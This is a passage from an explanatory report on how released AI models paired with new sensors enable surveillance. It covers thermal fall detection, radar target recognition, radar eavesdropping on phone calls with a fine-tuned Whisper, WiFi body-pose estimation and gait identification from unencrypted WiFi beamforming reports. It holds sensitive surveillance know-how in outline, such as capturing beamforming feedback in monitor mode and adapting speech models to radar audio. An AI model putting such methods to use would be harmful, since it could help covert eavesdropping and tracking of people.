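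The most practical test comes from a company developing a home monitor for older people. In *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, Junca and Junca (2026) showed short thermal videos to an unmodified Gemini 3.8 Flash. The laboratory videos had only 32 × 24 pixels, too few to show a face. Gemini caught 69% of the staged falls by people whose recordings the researchers had set aside for testing, and raised no false alarms on 499 clips without a fall.

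Many of the misses were caused by one sentence in the prompt, an instruction that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. With that sentence removed, Gemini caught 83% of the falls. In an occupied bedroom, where the camera had more pixels and a microphone, the same change raised the number of visible staged falls it caught from four to all nine. But it also led Gemini to report a fall when somebody deliberately lay down on the floor.

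Gemini's main advantage over specialised software was that it raised fewer false alarms in the bedroom. Two conventional detectors, fitted to the laboratory recordings, caught nearly every fall in the laboratory but raised 14 and 24 false alarms a day in the home. Gemini raised none in 76 hours of ordinary life, with either prompt. The test covered one room and nine falls, and the detectors might have done better with training data from that room. Still, a general-purpose model worked in a new place with no training on the sensor, which WiFi systems often fail to do. Very little of the set-up is specific to falls, so someone could use the same camera with a different prompt to ask when the room is empty or who is sharing the bed, although Junca and Junca did not test this.

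### Radar images and military vehicles

Satellites and aircraft can also make images with radar. In synthetic aperture radar (SAR), a moving antenna sends out radio pulses, and a computer combines the echoes from many positions into one image. SAR works at night and through cloud, but its images are grainy and distorted, and people need training to read them.

General-purpose models have also struggled with radar images. *Earth-OneVision* (2026) lists GPT-4o's scores on multiple-choice questions about satellite images as 64.1 with ordinary images, 47.8 with radar and 61.1 with both, so adding radar made the model slightly worse. GPT-4o is an old model, and the thermal results suggest that newer ones might do better. Fine-tuning can make a large difference. According to *SARLANG-1M* (2025), models trained on its more than a million pairs of radar images and text performed about as well as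 human experts.

There is little public evidence on security uses. *Reframing SAR Target Recognition as Visual Reasoning* (July 2025) noted that nobody had comprehensively evaluated whether general-purpose models can recognise targets in radar images. The most relevant experiment since then is in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), in which Ramirez, Overman and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT, an open model that reads images and text, on 3,112 radar images of tanks, troop carriers and other targets. They adjusted only about 0.06% of its parameters, on a single graphics card. The model then identified 11 types of target with up to 98% accuracy, a skill that the researchers say may take a human analyst months of training and years of practice.

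That figure probably overstates how useful the model would be in the field. The images date from 1995 and 1996 and include only one vehicle of each type. The training images show it from a radar angle of 17 degrees and the test images from 15 degrees, so the model never had to recognise a different vehicle of the same type. Ramirez and colleagues also warn that the images of two vehicles were taken at a different site and processed with different software, which may have given the model clues unrelated to the vehicles.

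Specialised programs have worked on these images for three decades, so the ability is not new. The fine-tuned model also lost much of what makes a general-purpose model useful. When the researchers asked a version trained on short captions whether a vehicle had wheels or tracks, it nearly always repeated a caption instead of answering. The low cost is worrying, since anyone with a suitable set of labelled images could do the same with a downloaded model.

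*RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is a broader military benchmark, but it covers only visible light. The team, which includes several researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology, collected 10,738 satellite images of military scenes in 24 countries and tested 52 models. Without training on the task, the models performed only moderately, and they were particularly weak at locating objects and at complex reasoning. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test of a current frontier model with infrared or radar added.

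## Wireless-Tap: a speech recogniser fed by radar

Researchers at Pennsylvania State University have used a radar and an AI speech recogniser to transcribe phone calls. The radar sensed the tiny vibrations that a voice makes in the body of the phone. The recogniser was Whisper, a specialised speech-to-text model that OpenAI released in 2022 for anyone to download. GPT-4o and Gemini had been used with new sensors without retraining, and the gains were modest. The Penn State team fine-tuned Whisper for the radar and achieved considerably larger gains.

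### How a radar picks up a voice

During a call, the earpiece makes the phone vibrate by about 7 micrometres (0.007 mm). A radar usually measures distance by timing how long its signal takes to return. The smallest difference in distance the Penn State radar can detect this way is 3.75 cm, more than 5,000 times the size of the vibration.

The phase of the returning wave is much more sensitive. As with WiFi, it turns through a full circle whenever the signal's path grows by one wavelength:

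φ = 4πd/λ

Here φ is the phase, d is the distance to the phone and λ is the wavelength. The formula has 4π instead of 2π because the wave travels to the phone and back. The radar works at 77–81 GHz, where the wavelength is just under 4 mm, so a movement of 7 micrometres shifts the phase by about 1.3 degrees. At the WiFi frequency used in Wi-Chat, the same movement would shift it by less than a tenth of a degree.

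The radar measures the phase thousands of times a second, and these measurements trace out the sound wave. The resulting audio is bad. *mmWave-Whisper* (Basak, Padarthi and Gowda, 2024) reports that the speech is at most about three times as powerful as the noise and that little of it survives above 1.5 kHz. Consonants such as k, p, s and t are concentrated around 2 kHz, according to *We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar!* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025), so the radar loses much of what distinguishes one word from another.

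An eavesdropper would get only the distant caller's side of the conversation, because that is what the earpiece plays, but bystanders normally can't hear that side. In *mmSpy*, their first paper on the subject, Basak and Gowda argue that the method works even when a microphone next to the radar would pick up nothing, and that noise in the room does not disturb it.

### From ten words to whole sentences

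The group has published three versions of the system:

| System | What it recognised | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| mmSpy (2022) | One of ten digits or ten command words | 83% falling to 44% | 30 cm to 1.8 m |
| mmWave-Whisper (2024) | Sentences, 10,000-word vocabulary | 45% of words | 25 cm to 1.25 m |
| Wireless-Tap (2025) | Sentences, 10,000-word vocabulary | 59% of words falling to 2% | 50 cm to 3 m |

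The lower percentages in the later rows come from a much harder task. Random guessing picks the right digit out of ten 10% of the time, but almost never picks the right word from a vocabulary of 10,000. The later scores also count missing and added words as errors.

The 2022 and 2024 experiments used the same commercial radar module and the same model of Samsung phone, and the 2024 team cleaned up the signal with a method from the 2022 paper. The main change was the recogniser. In 2022 the researchers trained small networks that could only choose from a fixed list. In 2024 they used Whisper, which had already learned broadly how English sounds and which words tend to follow one another, so most of the advance probably came from the model rather than the sensor.

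*Wireless-Tap* (Basak and Gowda, 2025) reports a word accuracy of 59.25% at 50 cm and 2% at 300 cm. Some press accounts combined the better accuracy with the longer distance. iHLS's *Radar-Based Eavesdropping* describes a radar about three metres from the phone and gives the accuracy as about 60%. heise online's *Treacherous vibrations* gives 60% without saying at what distance, and gives the range as up to 6 metres, twice the furthest distance in the paper. The 2022 system worked at up to 6 feet, which may explain the mistake. New Atlas' *Radar can eavesdrop on your phone just by picking up internal vibrations* correctly gives the accuracy as nearly 60% at about 50 cm.

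Even at close range, the transcripts are hard to trust because the mistakes read like normal English. In the 2024 test, "his constancy to her was now rewarded" became "her consciousness of her was now in order". Basak and colleagues point out that skilled lip readers identify only 30–40% of words and infer the rest from context. But a lip reader usually knows the speaker and the topic, and can often ask the speaker to repeat something, whereas an eavesdropper has a transcript that doesn't show which half is wrong.

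Context also helps little with numbers, and the 2022 paper gives credit card details as an example of what an attacker might steal. If each digit has an 83% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 16 digits of a card number right is about 5%. The attacker might do better if the caller repeated the number.

The sentences in the 2024 test came from LibriSpeech, a collection of people reading old books aloud, which the researchers played through the phone. People on real calls mumble and interrupt each other. Some of these books or readings may also have been in Whisper's training data, which came from the internet. In 2025 the researchers added a user study with a person holding the phone to their ear. This was more realistic because a hand moves the phone much further than the earpiece does.

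### Training one per cent of the parameters

The researchers adapted Whisper with low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of fine-tuning introduced in *LoRA* (2021). A neural network stores most of what it has learned in large tables of numbers, called weight matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of these numbers. Low-rank adaptation leaves each original matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

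W′ = W + BA

Training adjusts only B and A. A typical matrix in the largest version of Whisper has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, or about 1.6 million numbers. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, together they contain 81,920 numbers, about 5% as many. The method assumes that a new task needs only a fairly simple correction to what the model already does, one that a thin pair of matrices can express. The Penn State team added such pairs to only some of the matrices, so it trained about 16 million numbers, equal to 1% of Whisper's 1.55 billion. *LoRA* reports that on GPT-3, a much larger model, the method cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 and performed at least as well as full fine-tuning.

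Because few radar recordings of speech existed, the researchers first trained the model on 460 hours of ordinary recorded speech, degraded by computer to resemble radar audio, and then on 772 real radar recordings. The first stage took 45 hours, and the model fitted on a single graphics card.

The Penn State team could hardly have built a comparable recogniser from scratch with so little data. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of speech. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Whisper, reports that a smaller version trained on 3,405 hours got 30.5% of words wrong on ordinary English recordings, compared with 9.9% for the same version trained on the full dataset. The Penn State team had about a seventh of those 3,405 hours.

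Basak and colleagues do not report how well Whisper did on the radar recordings before they fine-tuned it, so their experiment does not show how much the fine-tuning added to what Whisper could already do. A later experiment with a different recogniser does separate the two.

### Listening to a loudspeaker through a plastic film

Han and colleagues built mmSpeech, which uses radar to eavesdrop on a loudspeaker, such as one playing the other side of an online meeting. They used SenseVoice, another speech recogniser already trained on ordinary audio. A separate network first cleaned up the radar signal and filled in missing frequencies. The researchers then fine-tuned the part of SenseVoice that processes sound and left the part that writes the text unchanged.

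| What SenseVoice received | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Real speech | 7% |
| Raw radar vibrations | 87% |
| Vibrations after clean-up | 70% |
| Vibrations after clean-up, with SenseVoice fine-tuned | 34% |

Cleaning up the audio cut the error rate by 17 percentage points, and fine-tuning cut it by another 36. Anyone who connected the released model to the radar without adapting it would have concluded that the two did not work together. People may understand such audio better than an unadapted recogniser does. Twenty volunteers rated the sound quality of the cleaned-up speech at 4.14 out of 5 on average, although rating how a recording sounds is easier than transcribing it.

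The test conditions made eavesdropping easier. Somebody had to place a sheet of aluminium-coated plastic, like that used in crisp packets, half a metre from the loudspeaker, because this material vibrates well and reflects radar. The loudspeaker played at 75 decibels and the radar stood 1.5 metres from the film. The reconstructed sound was clearly worse at 55 decibels, slightly worse when the radar was 4.5 metres away, and much worse when the radar was at a 45-degree angle to the film. Han and colleagues describe the system as working through walls, but the barriers they tested were glass, acrylic and cardboard. The 34% error rate was for new sentences from speakers whose voices were in the training data. For unfamiliar speakers they report only sound quality, which was a little lower.

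People have also combined released speech models with sensors other than radar. *Invisible Ears at Your Fingertips* (2025) describes a system that recovers speech from vibrations picked up by a computer mouse, with Whisper as its last stage. It reached about 62% accuracy at classifying recordings of spoken digits and other speech. This is easier than transcribing free speech, so the figure is not comparable with the 59% from Wireless-Tap.

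### What OpenAI tested before releasing Whisper

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI tested Whisper extensively on ordinary audio. On 14 sets of English recordings, including phone conversations and meetings, it got an average of 12.8% of words wrong. They also added white noise and the chatter of a crowded pub to recordings, and in loud pub noise Whisper beat all 14 models they compared it with. On 25 recordings that included phone and internet calls, professional transcribers working without software beat Whisper by only a fraction of a percentage point. They also tested translation and language identification. They used Whisper as released in every test and left fine-tuning to future work.

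OpenAI's scores would have been little use for predicting what Whisper could do on radar audio after two days of further training. The noise tests gave some indication, since a model that can follow speech in a loud pub might also cope with a noisy radar signal. But radar audio is also muffled, and the SenseVoice results suggest that an unadapted recogniser would have done very badly on it.

Evaluators could have run a better test without a radar by muffling ordinary recordings, adding noise, fine-tuning Whisper on some of them and measuring its accuracy on the rest. The Penn State team made its training data in a similar way, and Basak and Gowda had described an earlier version of the technique in 2022, a few months before Whisper came out. The test would have missed some peculiarities of the real signal and could not have shown how quickly accuracy falls with distance, but it would probably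 still have shown that Whisper could learn to transcribe speech from a very poor signal. OpenAI would first have needed somebody to think of vibration sensors, or at least to ask what Whisper could do with much worse audio than people normally want to transcribe.

OpenAI did consider surveillance. The model card on Hugging Face's *Whisper* page, a short document on what the model is for and where it fails, is partly copied from OpenAI's original. It warns that easier speech recognition could "enable more actors to build capable surveillance technologies" or expand existing surveillance, and it advises against transcribing recordings of people made without their consent. It also acknowledges that fine-tuning may bring out further abilities, such as telling speakers apart, that nobody has robustly evaluated. The page links to a guide to fine-tuning Whisper with as little as five hours of labelled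 audio.

OpenAI considered the risk that surveillance could use its model to cheaply transcribe large amounts of recorded audio. It played down this risk in the card, reasoning that the cost of transcription is probably not what limits surveillance. That may be right for a police force with thousands of hours of tapped calls. But for someone with a radar, the obstacle was that the signal was too poor to understand, and a better recogniser helps with that. OpenAI identified the right kind of harm, but its reason for not worrying much about it did not apply to new sensors.

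### Connections the developer never sees

Whisper has open weights, so anyone can download its trained parameters. OpenAI published them with the code for running the model, as a foundation for applications and further research. The European Open Source AI Index notes that the training code is not public and the training data is not fully documented, but people can adapt Whisper without either.

When researchers send plots of WiFi signals to GPT-4o, the plots pass through OpenAI's servers, so the company could in principle notice an unusual use, refuse the request or close the account. The Penn State team trained Whisper on its own graphics card, so it did not have to send OpenAI the radar recordings or ask for permission, and OpenAI had no technical means of stopping it. OpenAI acknowledges in Whisper's model card that nobody can restrict a model to its intended uses after release.

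OpenAI also can't undo the release, because other people would still have copies if it removed Whisper from its own pages. The parameters added by low-rank adaptation are easy to share too, because all 16 million fit in a file of about 30 megabytes. One person could do the training and others could add the file to their own copies of Whisper, although they would still need the radar and the software that turns its signal into audio.

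This makes testing before release more important for an open model, since it is the developer's last chance to act on the results. OpenAI may still have been right to release Whisper. People use speech recognition for captions and other accessibility tools, the radar attack gets almost every word wrong at three metres, and mmSpeech worked without Whisper. Open weights also let university researchers find the problem and publish it. But a developer that learns of such a connection after release can do little except warn people. Basak and colleagues propose two defences, neither of which involves the model: shielding the earpiece so that less of its vibration reaches the outside of the phone, and jamming the radar.

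## RuView and DensePose From WiFi: body pose from radio signals

The Penn State team could fine-tune Whisper because it had the text of every sentence it played through the phone. Labels for body pose are harder to get, since nobody can look at a radio recording of a person waving and mark where the elbow is. Researchers instead film the same scene and have a vision model mark the elbow in the video. A specialised network trained on the radio recordings and these labels can estimate posture from radio alone, sometimes through a wall. Its accuracy tends to drop in rooms that were not in the training data, which is a good reason to be careful about RuView, an open-source project that has advertised body tracking on $9 chips.

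### Learning from a camera

An early system of this kind was MIT's RF-Pose, which Zhao, Li and colleagues described in *Through-Wall Human Pose Estimation Using Radio Signals* (2018). They attached a webcam to a radio and recorded each scene with both at once. OpenPose, an existing vision model, processed the video and produced a map for each of 14 points on the body, such as the left elbow, showing how likely the point was to be in each part of the picture. A second network received only the radio reflections from the same moments and learned to produce the same maps. Training made this sum as small as possible:

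Σ L(T(I), S(R))

Here, I is a video frame and R is the matching radio recording. T is OpenPose, the teacher, and S is the radio network, the student. L measures the difference between their maps, and the sum runs over all the paired recordings. Training changes only S, and afterwards the system no longer needs the camera.

The radio was a custom device rather than a WiFi router, though it used similar frequencies. It could separate reflections about 10 cm apart in distance and 15 degrees apart in direction, so the network received something like two blurry pictures of the room, one from above and one from the side. At these frequencies a body reflects radio much as a mirror reflects light, so an arm at the wrong angle reflects nothing back to the receiver. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave the network 3.3 seconds of signal at a time, so that a limb missing at one moment could show up at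 another. The score was half as high when the network received only a fifth of a second.

They recorded more than 50 hours in 50 places around the campus and tested the system in places that were not in its training data. They scored it by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system detects the people who are there, places their joints accurately and makes few false detections. Against hand-drawn labels, RF-Pose scored 62.4 and OpenPose 68.8. When a wall stood between the equipment and the people, OpenPose couldn't detect them. RF-Pose still scored 58.1, although its training data contained no such scenes, because the wall weakened the radio signal but left its structure intact.

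RF-Pose even outscored its teacher, OpenPose, by 93.3 to 77.8 when the researchers accepted rough matches, partly because OpenPose drew skeletons on posters and reflections. Another network, trained on the skeletons from RF-Pose, correctly identified which of 100 people was walking in 83–84% of cases, whether or not a wall was in the way.

Tests of OpenPose on photographs could not have revealed any of this. OpenPose's output was good enough to train another network to see through walls, which OpenPose itself can't do. Anyone assessing a vision model would have to consider what people can train with its labels, as well as what they can connect to it.

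### From a custom radio to WiFi

Geng, Huang and De la Torre (2023), in *DensePose From WiFi*, tried the same approach at Carnegie Mellon with ordinary WiFi signals. Their method needs a transmitter and a receiver with three antennas each, and they suggest a pair of routers costing about $30 apiece. They used an earlier project's recordings of eight people going about daily activities in 16 arrangements of people, furniture and antennas, some in a lab office and some in a classroom. Vision models again supplied the labels. This time, besides finding joints, the network had to work out which of 24 regions of the body's surface appeared at each point in the picture.

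For each video frame, the network received five CSI samples on 30 frequencies from nine pairs of antennas. That makes 1,350 amplitudes and 1,350 phases, each of which summarises the whole room. The first part of the network expanded these 2,700 numbers into about 2.8 million, arranged like a colour image, and the rest processed them much as it would a photograph. Most of the detail in the result therefore has to come from what the network learned about bodies during training, which may be why its output can look more convincing than the signal justifies. The network was likely to draw the wrong body parts when a pose was rare in the training data, and it also had trouble with three or more people.

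Geng and colleagues compared the WiFi system with a network that used the camera:

| Test (AP) | WiFi | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people, familiar layouts | 43.5 | 84.7 |
| Finding people, new layout | 27.3 | 60.6 |
| Mapping the body's surface, familiar layouts | 45.3 | 81.8 |
| Mapping the body's surface, new layout | 25.4 | 60.2 |

The paper's abstract describes the performance as comparable to that of image-based approaches, but WiFi scored only about half as much. The comparison is a little unfair to WiFi, because the labels came from a vision model very similar to the camera network. (The scores are also not comparable with those of RF-Pose, which come from a different task and from labels drawn by people.)

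In the new layout, the WiFi system's score for finding people fell 37%, and its score for mapping their bodies fell 44%. The camera network's scores fell 28% and 26%. The true gap between familiar and unfamiliar rooms may be wider. For the familiar layouts, the researchers picked 80% of the frames at random for training and tested on the rest. The video had 20 frames a second, so nearly every test frame had a neighbour in the training data from a twentieth of a second earlier or later. The new layout was also in the classroom, where the network had already trained on other layouts, and the researchers didn't test the system in another building.

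### Why a new room is a problem

RF-Pose had coped with unfamiliar places, and part of the explanation is probably its radio. The smallest difference in distance that a radio can resolve by timing depends on its bandwidth, the range of frequencies it covers:

Δd = c / 2B

Here c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth. A resolution of 10 cm requires about 1.5 GHz. The WiFi signals in *DensePose From WiFi* covered 40 MHz, which gives a resolution of 3.75 m, about the length of a room. A receiver with so little bandwidth can't use distance to separate a person's reflection from the wall's, so it records their sum.

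The arrows from the Wi-Chat section show why a network trained in one room can fail in another. Suppose the reflections from one room's walls and furniture add up to a fixed arrow of length 5 pointing right, and a person's reflection is an arrow of length 1. When the person raises an arm, their arrow swings from pointing right to pointing up, and the amplitude falls from 6 to about 5.1. In another room, where the fixed arrow points up, the same movement makes the amplitude rise from about 5.1 to 6. A network that learned in the first room that a fall means a raised arm would mistake a raised arm for a lowered one in the second. Moving a sofa or an antenna can cause the same error.

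Software can subtract the fixed part of the signal, but Jiang, Yan and colleagues, in *Scale What Counts, Mask What Matters* (November 2025), point out that this may also remove slow movements and signs of posture, which a pose system needs. They tried to solve the problem with more data. They combined 14 public datasets into 1.3 million CSI samples from four kinds of device, hid 80% of each sample and trained a network, without labels, to fill in the missing parts. They then fine-tuned the network on labelled recordings and tested it in rooms it had not trained on.

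| Task | New room, no pre-training | New room, pre-trained | Familiar rooms, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 activities (XRF55) | 6.8% | 19.8% | 77.6% |
| 9 activities, several people (WiMANS) | 37.7% | 47.3% | 42.5% |
| 9 hand gestures (Widar 3.0) | 33.5% | 41.2% | 91.5% |
| Which of 11 people is walking (GaitID) | 50.4% | 66.1% | 98.6% |

Pre-training added between 7.7 and 15.7 percentage points in new rooms. Across all the main tests, which also included new people and new walking routes, the gains ranged from 2.2 to 15.7 points. These gains are real but leave most of the problem unsolved. Anyone who saw only the 91.5% for gestures would expect a working product, but the figure falls to 41.2% in a new room. WiMANS, which has several people moving at once, was hard even in familiar rooms.

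The gain also depended on having recordings from similar set-ups. When the researchers left the gesture dataset out of pre-training altogether, which is closer to what a new user would face, the improvement in the new room shrank from 7.7 points to 5.1. Pre-training on 5 GHz recordings raised new-room accuracy on the 2.4 GHz band only from 17.4% to 17.7%.

Accuracy grew steadily with the logarithm of the data size. Pre-training on 1% of the samples gave roughly no benefit, so a hundredfold increase in data added about eight points on gestures in a new room. If the trend continues, another eight points would take about 130 million samples. A much larger network added less than one point. Jiang and colleagues conclude that data is the bottleneck. They had to discard the signal's phase because some datasets lacked it.

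They did not test body pose, which requires finer detail than naming a gesture. A year later, *MIMORPHEUS* (2026), a paper on estimating pose from radar, still describes radio pose systems as needing substantial data collected for each sensing set-up.

### RuView's claims and its measurements

RuView uses the ESP32, a chip with built-in WiFi. One board costs about $9, and a set of three to six costs about $54. The project dates from June 2025, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, and tens of thousands of people have starred it on GitHub. According to its README, the project's introductory page, RuView can detect pose, breathing, heart rate and presence through walls and in the dark.

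An earlier RuView README, preserved in a copy of the project, gives much better figures than the August 2026 README. Both measure pose accuracy with PCK@20, the share of joints that a model places within a set distance of their true position. That distance is a fifth of a reference length, usually the torso's, or roughly 10 cm on an adult.

| Ability | Earlier README | Later README |
|---|---|---|
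| Presence | 100% accuracy | Retracted; 82.3% on a different kind of test |
| Pose, after training with a camera | 92.9% | Evaluation pending; the target is 35% |
| Pose, model for a single $9 board | No separate figure | 3.0% |
| Pose, public recordings from a router | No figure | 82.7% |

The project retracted the 100% score because the test recording contained only one class. If someone is in the room throughout the recording, a program that always answers "yes" also scores 100%.

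The replacement figure, 82.3%, comes from a test of how the network compares snapshots of the signal. According to RuView's model page, the network learned from snapshots taken within two seconds of each other and others taken more than 30 seconds apart, and the test checks whether it represents the pair taken closer in time as more similar. Guessing would score 50%, and the raw signal already scores 66.4%. The network has learned something about how a radio environment changes over time, but the test does not measure whether it can detect presence. The later README still lists the 82.3% under presence detection, and another RuView model page still shows the 100% figure.

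The 82.7% pose figure comes from MM-Fi, a public dataset that researchers recorded with a TP-Link router and three receiving antennas. The project split the recordings at random, so the same people appear in training and testing. For people who were not in the training data, the README reports about 64%, rising to 72% after 30 seconds of calibration in the room. That is a respectable result for a router, but it doesn't show how well a $9 board would work. According to the README, one antenna on a single board does not capture enough spatial detail, and the predicted positions of most joints farther from the torso are nearly random. The software that runs the pose model doesn't use the trained network yet, and instead returns a skeleton in the middle of the picture with a confidence of zero.

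The README also describes accuracy as "synthetic until real-data validation", but only for a newer component that combines WiFi with radar and cellular signals. The project has so far tested that component on simulated data.

The breathing claim is the most believable. The software keeps the part of the signal that repeats between 0.1 and 0.5 times a second and counts the cycles. Engineers have done this for years, and it requires no neural network. The README's "6–30 BPM" is the filter's range converted to breaths per minute, not a measure of accuracy.

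No one seems to have independently measured RuView's accuracy on real hardware. CNX Software's *RuView project leverages ESP32 nodes for WiFi-based presence detection, pose estimation* (2026) reports that a critic found random numbers where the sensor data should have been. The outlet checked one file and found that the random numbers were gone. It thought the project was probably not useless, but could not find a video of the system working. In nateb2022's *WiFi DensePose*, a Hacker News forum thread, a commenter quoted a review from the project's own files that called it a "sophisticated mock system". Repo Explainer's *RuView*, an unsigned article, mentions users who reported good results with proper equipment, but gives no measurements.

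*AI-Powered WiFi Systems Enable Through-Wall Human Detection, Raising Privacy and Surveillance Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards, lists WiFi DensePose, RuView's original name, among projects with systems that detect poses through walls. The entry is probably wrong about what this software can do, although RF-Pose did use radio to estimate pose through a wall in 2018. An AI model wrote the summary, and the OECD does not present it as its official view, but someone compiling a list of dangerous capabilities could easily copy it.

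### What coding agents changed

Coding agents appear to have written a good part of RuView. The repository contains WiFi-DensePose's *Claude Code Configuration*, more than 400 lines of instructions for Anthropic's coding agent. Repo Explainer describes folders of specialised agents for tasks such as code review and security auditing, and a commit history in which the maintainer, Reuven Cohen, and "claude" are both heavily involved. It is unclear how much each contributed.

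The result looks like a mature product in many ways. The later README lists 105 add-on modules, including an 8 KB one that is supposed to detect concealed weapons, along with more than 200 documents explaining design decisions and a system for controlling drone swarms. This much code and documentation used to be a rough sign that a team had spent years on something and that it worked, but agents can now produce it around a function that returns a fixed skeleton.

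RuView also offers an interface to AI agents. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, and works with Claude Code and other coding agents. Of the six connected tools, four report presence, breathing or heart rate, and none reports pose. A general-purpose model could use these tools to answer a question like "Is anyone in the bedroom?", but its answer would be no more accurate than RuView's software, and it might state a wrong reading confidently. Release tests of the model would not need to cover WiFi to show whether it can call a tool, but they could not show whether the tool's answer is true.

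An evaluator could test fairly cheaply whether RuView detects people, using about $54 of boards, a router, a camera to record when someone is present, and a room that is empty about half the time and was not in the training data. They should compare RuView's score with that of a program that always gives the same answer. This test would have exposed the problem with the 100% figure within a day.

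Such projects deserve attention even when the first version does not work, because somebody with a coding agent can now attempt in days what took a university laboratory much longer, and hundreds of people can try at once. However, agents have not made it much easier to record people moving around in many different rooms, and Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that body tracking from WiFi lacks such recordings. A large public collection of matched video and WiFi recordings from thousands of homes would be a much better reason to retest than another repository.

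## BFId: identifying people from WiFi traffic

A radio system can learn to recognise people just from recordings of them walking, each labelled with the person's identity, without working out where their arms and legs are. In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology trained a small neural network on messages that ordinary WiFi devices send unencrypted. The network told 161 people apart by their walk with 99.5% accuracy. However, everyone in the test was also in the training data, and the network mostly failed to recognise the same people from a different angle.

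### Why WiFi devices send beamforming feedback

A router with several antennas can send the same data from all of them, but the copies reach a phone slightly out of step. Suppose two copies arrive equally strong and a quarter-turn apart. In the arrow picture from the Wi-Chat section, two arrows of length 1 at right angles add up to an arrow of length 1.41. If the router shifts one signal by a quarter-turn so that the arrows line up, they add up to an arrow of length 2, which doubles the power the phone receives. This technique is called beamforming, and it became an option in WiFi 5.

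The router can't measure the quarter-turn itself, so the phone has to report it. The router announces a test and sends a packet that contains a known pattern and no data. The phone compares what arrived with the pattern, which gives it the CSI. For each frequency, the CSI is a table H with a row for each of the phone's antennas and a column for each of the router's. The phone splits it into three parts:

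H = U S V†

V describes the combinations of router antennas that reach the phone best, S describes how strongly each combination gets through, and U describes how the phone's antennas receive them. (The † means swapping V's rows and columns and reversing every phase.) The router only needs V, so the phone keeps one column of V for each stream of data and converts it into angles, called the beamforming feedback information (BFI). In the example with two router antennas and one phone antenna, there are two angles, one recording the quarter-turn and the other recording that the two signals are equally strong. The angles change when somebody walks through the room.

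The designers of the WiFi standard meant these reports only to improve the connection. Devices send them as unencrypted management messages, so anyone in range can read them without the network's password.

CSI is harder to get than BFI because it stays inside the network card, and extracting it requires modified firmware that exists for only a few cards. Most earlier identification studies used an Intel card from 2008. BFI is sent over the air as an ordinary message, so a standard WiFi card can record it in monitor mode, which captures all traffic in range. Todt and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that fewer than 6% of WiFi devices in use supported CSI extraction, while more than half supported BFI.

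BFI also gives an eavesdropper more viewpoints than CSI. A listening device using CSI measures the path between the router and itself, while one using BFI can collect reports from every phone, laptop and television on the network that sends them, each describing a different path through the building.

### The Karlsruhe experiment

The researchers recorded 197 people in November 2024. Each person walked back and forth normally 20 times, then 10 times in each of four other conditions: with a backpack, with a crate of bottles, through a turnstile and at a faster pace. Four pairs of receivers recorded BFI and CSI at the same time. One pair stood parallel to the walking path, two stood across it at different heights, and one was in the next room. Because of technical faults, the recordings had usable BFI for only 161 people and usable CSI for 170.

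A normal walk produced about 40 beamforming reports over four seconds. Each report held ten angles at each of 74 frequencies, or 740 numbers in total. The researchers fed the reports to an LSTM, a standard recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Its last layer assigned each enrolled person a probability of being the walker. The researchers did almost nothing to clean up the signal, because they wanted to know what an attacker with no knowledge of radio could achieve.

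The researchers trained the network on 80% of the normal walks and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times with different splits. The network identified people correctly 99.5% of the time (± 0.38), or about six mistakes in 1,260 walks. Of the 24 earlier CSI systems the paper lists, 21 had been tested on fewer than 50 people and only one on more than 50.

The same approach scored 82.4% on CSI from 170 people according to the paper's main results, or 84.3% according to its comparison with earlier work. This surprised the researchers, because devices calculate BFI from CSI and lose information when they do. They suggest that the compression removes noise. But the comparison was not quite equal, because they used only CSI readings that covered 53 frequencies and left out others that covered 2,025. An older model designed for CSI also beat theirs on the same CSI recordings. The experiment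 shows that an attacker can identify people without CSI, but it doesn't establish that BFI contains more information about a person than CSI does.

A network trained on BFI from normal walking alone still reliably recognised people in the other four styles. With CSI, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60% for people carrying a backpack or crate, and to about 10% for those walking fast or through the turnstile. BFI accuracy stayed above 90% even when the network was trained on only a fifth of the normal walks, or about eight per person.

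The researchers sent heavy traffic through the WiFi network to trigger about ten reports a second, but an ordinary household might produce fewer. When they removed reports from the recordings and retrained the model, accuracy fell only slightly.

### Where the 99.5% applies

The most serious limit is that accuracy depends on the viewpoint. The network worked well at each of the four positions when the researchers trained and tested it at the same one. When they trained it at the first position and tested it at any of the others, accuracy was below 5%. Even between the two most similar positions, which differed only in height, accuracy was little more than 25%. This is much like the new-room problem in pose estimation. An attacker would need new training data whenever the router or the reporting device moved, so a television that stays in one place is more useful to an attacker than a phone.

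The setting was also controlled. The participants were mostly students, with an average age of 23, and followed a fixed path. The researchers asked them not to wear baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heels. This may have made their gait easier to detect, but it also made their effects on the radio signal more alike.

All the walks appear to come from a single visit of up to an hour per person, so the network may partly have recognised what people were wearing that day. The researchers did check whether it was recognising some other feature of the session, such as a change in the room. They gave it recordings of the empty room from between sessions, and its top two guesses included the person who came just before or after only 2.3% of the time. This makes a change in the room an unlikely explanation, but the check can't rule out clothing because nobody was in those recordings. Testing the same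 people a month later would help, and the researchers list long-term reliability as an open question.

An attacker also needs labelled recordings. Todt and colleagues suggest using the address a phone broadcasts as the label. A government could record people who carry their phones past a café on ordinary days, then recognise them when they leave their phones at home to attend a protest. The government would not need to know anyone's name, since the aim is to link two recordings of the same person.

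### When strangers walk past

The researchers tested BFId on closed-set identification, in which everyone who appears is already in the database and the system only has to choose between them. In open-set identification, the system must also recognise when somebody is not in the database. BFId cannot do this, so it would match any stranger to one of the 161 people. The researchers acknowledge that they could not test it on people outside the training data.

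An attacker could add a threshold and ignore any match the network is unsure about. Suppose that 10,000 strangers walk past and the system still wrongly matches 0.5% of them to somebody in the database:

10,000 × 0.005 = 50 false alarms

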